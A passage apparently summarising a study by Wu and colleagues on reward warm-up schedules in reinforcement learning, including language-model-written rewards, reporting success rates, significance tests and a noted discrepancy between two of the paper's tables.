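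| Warm-up of 100, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The shorter warm-up had the highest averages, but its improvement in peak success over the task reward alone wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.305). Extra training closed much of the gap in peak success but none of the gap in final success.

With rewards written by language models, the benefit of the shorter warm-up depended on the set of candidates. Peak success rose from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set and from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Wu and colleagues also chose schedules on some seeds and tested them on five other seeds. For the second set, the paper reports the result of this test as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another, so it is unclear whether the chosen schedule helped.

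Two further tasks couldn't show which schedule was better, because every schedule tested reached the maximum score in balancing a ball and none achieved meaningful success in stacking cubes.
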